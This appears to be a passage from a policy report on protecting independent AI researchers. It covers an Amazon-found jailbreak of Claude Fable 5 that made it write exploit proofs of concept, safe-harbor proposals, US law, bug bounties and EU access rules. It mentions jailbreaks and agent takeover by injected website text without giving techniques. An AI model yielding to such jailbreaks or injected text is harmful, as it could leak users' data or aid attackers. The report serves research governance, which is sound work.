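Outside findings can have much more serious consequences for a developer than bad publicity. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government moved to restrict access to it and to the related Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration. Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a security flaw.

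Security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and repair flaws, though attackers can use them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work and that the report didn't describe mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organized a letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its restrictions. Most of the people Axios quotes opposed the restrictions, so the article covers the objections more fully than the government's reasons.

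This case shows why a developer might want to control outside testing, though it doesn't involve a developer punishing a researcher. If a report on a single jailbreak can help persuade a government to restrict a company's best models, the company has a strong reason to learn of such findings first and dispute them quickly. It may become less willing to authorize jailbreaking by people it doesn't know, but more willing to cooperate with credible outsiders, since it will need someone to vouch for it. Anthropic called in an outside security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, and the administration responded by portraying that person as a "radical Democrat".

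Amazon was also in a different position from a university group. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud platform and builds competing models. Anthropic could hardly cut off a partner of that size over an unwelcome report, so Amazon's *p* was close to zero. But Amazon's commercial interests gave outsiders other reasons to question its motives.

Few people could examine the evidence while the government was deciding what to do. A published paper comparing four or five companies' models on the same prompts would have let other experts check Stamos's claim that the problem was common to all of them. An academic group could run those tests from ordinary accounts, but it would need permission to use the jailbreaks from any developer with a rule like Anthropic's. The companies with the most at stake could therefore delay the research that would settle the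 question.

### How far reputation, money and trust protect researchers

A developer that punishes a critic risks its reputation, which protects researchers well when the punishment is visible and the critic is known. For example, Anthropic made its hidden limits on Fable 5 public after AI researchers objected. But public criticism didn't stop Facebook from suspending the NYU team or X from ending free access. It also does little against quiet refusals. If a credit program accepts 30% of applications, a critic who doesn't get a second grant has no way to show that the first paper was the reason, and even a fair developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

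For studies of a public model's behavior, the most convincing reply to the goodwill argument is that researchers can also buy access. The short study of 10,000 conversations costs $560 at list price on GPT-6.2 Astra, so many departments could pay for it without asking the company for anything. The developer then has less reason to know about the paper in advance and no grant to withhold, though it can still close the account.

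Some kinds of access, such as access to usage data or unreleased models, aren't for sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Where access is for sale, its price can rise, as it did at X. Competition makes a similar increase less likely for ordinary API use, at least while several companies sell models of comparable quality.

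The last reply is that trust makes research better. Wagner saw Meta's researchers readily offer advice on methods, which the academics were free to reject. The academics also ran experiments on the platform that they couldn't have run without the company. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses that it could hardly have found through an API. But trust doesn't guarantee adequate access. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research worked from OpenAI's offices when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

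Trust also makes the goodwill problem worse. The more a researcher learns from a company, the more they lose if they offend its staff and access is withdrawn. Richer data might improve the research considerably, but it would also increase the pressure to soften it. In the earlier example, if richer data raised the value of access from $200,000 to $400,000, the risk the group could tolerate would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

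Researchers can reduce that pressure by limiting what they accept, as the academics in Meta's election project did when they refused the company's money. But they could afford to refuse because their universities and other funders paid for research assistants and public relations. Wagner doubts that scholars in many other countries could do the same, which is one reason he doesn't recommend the project as a model.

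## What protections for researchers exist, and what has been proposed?

Only researchers with another source of funding can refuse a company's money, and refusing it doesn't stop the company from suspending their accounts. Most proposals for protecting researchers are therefore meant to limit the developer's power. Under some, developers would promise not to punish good-faith research. Under others, someone other than the developer would decide who gets access, or who receives the money to pay for it.

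The values group's 10,000 conversations break neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy, so the group mainly needs protection against a mistaken suspension. A follow-up study could be riskier if it added a ninth kind of pushback, a jailbreak from a published paper, to test whether a model that withstands argument also withstands a trick. With 50 questions and 25 repetitions of each, this would add 1,250 conversations, which Anthropic forbids without prior authorization.

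### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise that these researchers won't lose their accounts because of their research, or that a fair appeal will restore access. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

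Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would treat the research as authorized access to its computers and would not sue researchers for circumventing technical protections. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the work, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. These promises would cover tests for any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits, so the values group could run its jailbreak experiment.

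A developer can't promise researchers that the state won't prosecute them. In some countries, deliberately generating certain content, particularly with image and video generators, is a crime even when done to test a model. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect such tests through statutes or published prosecution policies.

The technical safe harbor is a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. The developer would also agree not to use a conflict with its own interests as a reason to restrict research. It would arrange independent and timely review of research proposals, offer a transparent appeals process, and reinstate researchers it had penalized by mistake.

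In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had opened to testing, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and stop if they came across other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

That last duty could make the values group wait three months to publish a finding that it can now publish at once, if the developer classed a model's giving in to argument as a vulnerability. Delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but it protects nobody when the finding is that a model gives in to persistent users.

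### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal safe harbor is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith. If the developer alone decides, it can withdraw protection when a finding has angered the company, which is when the researcher needs protection most.

Under the proposal, researchers in a legal dispute would have to show a court that they had followed the agreed rules. Account suspensions need a quicker procedure, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organization would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers, and be responsible for any misuse of the keys. Social media research has a precedent in the University of Michigan, which acts as an intermediary for access to data from Meta's election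 project.

This would move much of the vetting work from the developer to the universities. Many already have committees that review research on human participants, but a study that questions only a language model usually doesn't need their review, so a university would have to set up a new procedure. Administrators might also become too cautious if one misused key could end the whole university's access, and reject a jailbreak experiment that the developer might have allowed.

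A second design combines registration with an independent appeal. Before starting, a research group would register its API key, members, affiliations, research goals and timetable, along with any sensitive topics that break the usage policy. If monitoring software later flagged the account, the developer would check whether the group belonged to a recognized institution, whether the prompts fit the registered plan, and whether there was any sign that the group had broken the disclosure rules. If the developer still had concerns, it could suspend the account, but it would have to give the group's supervisor or institution a reason.

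The group could appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer outside the company, under written criteria and within a fixed period such as 30 days. The developer could also ask the head of the department whether the university stood by the study.

Registration reasonably answers the objection that impostors would pose as researchers. In the earlier example, software couldn't tell 90 people testing safeguards from 90 who wanted to cause harm. If 80 of the testers had registered, a reviewer could identify them by comparing their keys and topics with the registration forms. An impostor would have to deceive a university or steal a registered key, and even then, prompts that didn't fit the registered study would arouse suspicion.

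The work would also be manageable. A developer that received 2,000 registrations a year and spent an hour on each would need about one full-time employee. It would need less staff time if it opened a form only when its software flagged the account, which would also limit what the developer learned about upcoming tests. The university could keep the values group's form sealed unless the account was flagged, so the developer couldn't prepare its model for the 50 questions.

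Neither design works well for people without an institution. Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney bans Longpre and colleagues cite, might have found nobody to vouch for him. Their proposal to include research nonprofits, such as EleutherAI and the African-language research network Masakhane, would help some independent researchers. The legal safe harbor is open to more people because it depends on how they conduct their research, not on who employs them. A fair technical safe harbor would let unregistered researchers appeal too, even if their cases took longer.

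### The legal risk in the United States

The proposal includes a promise not to sue because of two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and allows the computer's owner to sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

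The values group's main study carries little risk under the CFAA because the group has a valid key and sends text through the interface that the developer sells. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not exceed authorized access by searching a license plate database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who breaks a usage policy breaches a contract but probably does not commit computer fraud. The Court left open whether limits found only in contracts or policies could ever make access unauthorized.

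The law is less clear on jailbreaks, because a developer could argue that its safeguards mark the limit of what customers may access. Longpre and colleagues point out that when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A researcher who returns after a ban takes a much greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from it. For a suspended group, appealing is therefore safer than opening another account.

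In 2022, the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's data clearly concerns security, but a model's tendency to give up its values may not. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security platform HackerOne, warning that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

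Section 1201 prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. Whether a jailbreak does this is unsettled, because the safeguards mainly control what the model writes and the researcher never obtains the underlying software. To remove the doubt, researchers asked the US Copyright Office, which considers such requests every three years, for an exemption covering research on bias and other problems in generative AI.

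In October 2024, the office refused the exemption. It recognized the value of the research but concluded that most of the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing an account. Researchers can try again in the round due to end in 2027, but the office's reasoning suggests that even a successful request would do little for the values group, which needs the technical safe harbor more than a change to copyright law.

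### Seven developers in 2024, and what has changed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. The table shows the parts of their comparison most relevant to safe harbors, as of March 2024.

| Developer | Promise to researchers | Paid program for reporting security flaws | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic model safety research, with some ambiguity | Yes | Yes |
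| Google | None | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | Yes | None found |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial tests, without an explicit legal promise | No | None found |

Cohere's terms were unusually permissive, allowing "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted when it published a short version of the proposal. Researchers had to report any prohibited output and could use it only to document the attack. When researchers tried to find out whether OpenAI's usage policy made exceptions for research, they emailed an address for questions about papers and received no reply.

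Part of this table is now out of date. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff the month the paper appeared, and a new comparison would need to include xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic now has an appeal form and a bug bounty. Bug bounties have become more common, but research on model behavior is not much better protected.

The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that Google accepted reports of attacks on its models, including prompt attacks and model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. Stanford HAI concluded in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then don't change that conclusion.

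### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI went furthest in 2024, when it read an early draft of the proposal and then extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". A university group that studies whether a model keeps its values could plausibly qualify under the second category. But OpenAI left the scope vague, and its promise not to sue doesn't prevent it from suspending researchers' accounts.

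It is also unclear whether researchers can still rely on that extension. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) contains no safe harbor and refers researchers to separate rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounty programs. OpenAI's policy on numbering publicly known software flaws excludes model behavior, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. The values group should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the 2024 promise still applies and covers the planned prompts.

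OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that could lead to abuse or harm. The bounty covers, for example, attacks in which text on a website takes over an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, along with other ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. It may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A finding that ChatGPT gives up its stated values after an argument would be hard to fit under these rules, since it may have no single fix.

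Some private bounties pay for jailbreaks, but the developer chooses the target. A later version of OpenAI's biology bounty also requires a nondisclosure agreement, lasts about three months, and accepts only applicants with relevant experience, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It does not help a group that wants to study many questions of its own and publish the results.

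Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over security research that follows its disclosure policy. The policy doesn't cover tests of Anthropic's models, so the promise protects a researcher who discovers that Claude's website exposes private files, but not the values group.

Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith, the condition Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024. It says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, and it acknowledges reports within three business days. These assurances are useful, but a researcher has no outside body to turn to if Anthropic decides they did not act in good faith.

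In May 2026, Anthropic moved its vulnerability reports into a bug bounty on HackerOne and kept model behavior out of scope. Security testers must register with a special email address and add their HackerOne username to every request. The same method would let a registered group studying model values label its 1,250 jailbreak conversations, so a reviewer could recognize them before suspending the account.

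### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne runs reporting programs for many companies. In January 2026, it introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This promise goes considerably further than Anthropic's policy.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who test an AI system for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". They must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. A company that adopts the text exempts this work from conflicting terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis". It also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues.

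The values study fits this definition well, because a model that abandons its values under pressure is producing an unintended outcome, and the finding could help make it safer. The jailbreak follow-up fits too, since HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists "safety bypasses" among the things researchers may test. Research on a model's character for its own sake fits less clearly. If a psychologist asks 10,000 questions to learn whether Claude is more curious than ChatGPT, there may be no flaw to find, and the purpose is knowledge more than safety. Such a study needs little protection as long as it breaks no rule, but the psychologist couldn't rely on this text if the developer objected.

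Developers also worry that a competitor could copy a model through distillation and call it research. HackerOne addresses this by listing reverse engineering, training or duplicating a system "to create a competing product or service" as an example of conduct that may fall outside good faith. The values group could therefore train a small classifier to sort refusals from other answers, even though Anthropic's usage policy forbids this without authorization. A company that used the transcripts to train a rival chatbot would lose its protection.

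HackerOne says an organization shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the organization and the researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should try to reach agreement and, if they fail, look to established standards and practices. This is better than letting the organization decide alone, but HackerOne names no arbitrator, and researchers on model behavior have had far less time than security researchers to establish common practices.

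The text has two other weaknesses for the values group. It contains no promise to restore a suspended account, although a company that has waived its usage policy for a study would find a suspension hard to justify. HackerOne also notes that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers. If Anthropic adopted the text but still excluded model behavior from its bounty, the two documents would conflict, and the group would need to ask Anthropic which one applied.

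None of the leading developers is known to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. A company must switch it on itself, so having a program on HackerOne doesn't show that the company has accepted the text. Anthropic's bounty record of May 7, 2026 has no entry for the AI safe harbor. An older program, which Anthropic closed that day (Anthropic, 2026), was marked as using HackerOne's safe harbor for conventional security research but not the one for AI. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd. xAI has a bounty on HackerOne but directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address.

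Developers would give up little by adopting a safe harbor, since they could still act against people who cause harm. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors, provided that those who use them follow established practices and that someone is still liable for any harm.

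### Access under European law

Unlike a safe harbor, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to give researchers data, but it applies only to the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data for research on certain risks to society in the EU and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

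If the regulator approves the application, it asks the company for the data. The company can request a change within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on October 29, 2025.

Access under Article 40 differs greatly from Anthropic's usage-data pilot, in which the company chose its partners and had the final say over redactions. Suppose the values group wanted to know how often real users argue ChatGPT out of a position. A regulator would judge whether the question mattered enough to justify access. OpenAI could raise objections but couldn't reject the group because it disliked the question. The group would also have much less reason to soften an unwelcome finding, because the regulator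 would also judge its next application.

But Article 40 applies only to services designated by the European Commission, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A smaller chatbot could be exempt even if its data were very valuable. Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than most social media posts, so a regulator might approve access only to summaries or to data in a secure facility.

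The law gives researchers access to data that a company already holds, but not API credits or permission to jailbreak a model, so it doesn't help with the group's own experiment. It also does little for researchers without a university affiliation. Those at nonprofits can use a separate right to data that is publicly accessible on a platform, but chatbot conversations usually aren't public.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what the values group needs. The Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access after release. This includes access to the model's reasoning and to a version with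 the fewest safeguards, but the developer can set different conditions for each.

Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or publications. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms combine a legal and a technical safe harbor, and they set a deadline, which Anthropic's disclosure policy lacks.

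The values group would first have to become one of the evaluators. The developer publishes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators it needs, so the code only partly limits its discretion. The research must also concern serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of human control over AI. A group that tests whether users can talk a model out of its values could argue that the results bear on loss of control. A study of whether the model stays polite would probably not qualify. The promise against retaliation offers little protection to a customer who hasn't been accepted as an evaluator.

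### Public credits and pooled funds

Public programs can also help researchers cover the cost of experiments without tying the choice of project to the developer's interests. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives American researchers computing power, data and access to models, partly donated by companies. At the launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

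At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, a study of 10,000 long conversations costs $20,000, so OpenAI's donation would pay for 50 such studies. Since a public program can handle the applications, a group that criticizes OpenAI doesn't have to ask the company for its next grant. But the developer still decides how much to donate and for which subjects. Anthropic's ten places, for example, were for people using Claude, and the values group would not have qualified. Public money that researchers could spend on any developer's API would remove this limit, though they would still have to follow the developer's usage policy.

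Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a larger separation. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an independently governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The proposal concerns organizations licensed to check whether AI systems meet set requirements, but it addresses the same conflict that academics face when a developer gives them credits. Kalkar and colleagues draw on several earlier arrangements:

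| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | What to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis | The bank whose securities were rated | The bank | Banks could go to another agency if they disliked a rating |
| Reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | A regulator can make a firm pay without letting it pick the reviewer |
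| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The trust, not Meta, holds members' contracts | The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle manufacturers | Committees independent of the sponsors | Industry money can support research without industry choosing the projects |

The Health Effects Institute is the most useful precedent for academic work because it funds research, not just compliance checks. A similar institute for AI could collect money from developers, invite proposals about any model and have scientists choose among them. Giving 1,000 groups $20,000 each per year would cost $20 million plus administration. One year of grants would equal less than 8% of the more than $250 million OpenAI has committed to outside scientific research through 2027, and several developers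 would share the cost.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide their fund into five accounts. The one most relevant to academics, for shared methods and new entrants, would offer open grants for reusable tests, training and better access to information. The values group could apply if it turned its 50 questions and eight kinds of pushback into a test that others could repeat on new models. Another account would reserve money for replication, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. Evaluators would receive payment for completing agreed stages of work, but no bonus for favorable results or for finding more failures.

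A common fund would still need someone to decide who is qualified. If the administrator recognized only large, licensed organizations, a doctoral student would be no better off. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the requirements should depend on an organization's size, so that a small team might need only written procedures and declarations of conflicts of interest. Because Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field, which could receive money from such a fund, lawmakers should seek other views on how large the fees should be.

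Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. They recommend standard terms, so that a company can't look for the most lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A university could apply a similar rule, for example by having researchers who recently worked for a developer leave the final analysis of that developer's models to a colleague.

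US states have begun to pass laws on independent evaluation, but these mainly concern professional evaluators. California created a designation for such evaluators in September 2026 but did not require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent annual audits of catastrophic risks. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the laws, neither gives academics a right to an account, usage data or funding.

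An independent fund also wouldn't settle disputes over access, because a developer could pay its share and then refuse to give the chosen researchers what they need. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitrator with binding authority. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't get a good result by withholding information. An academic fund would need a similar rule for researchers' accounts. Otherwise the values group could win $20,000 from an independent committee and still lose access to the model after its first 1,000 conversations.
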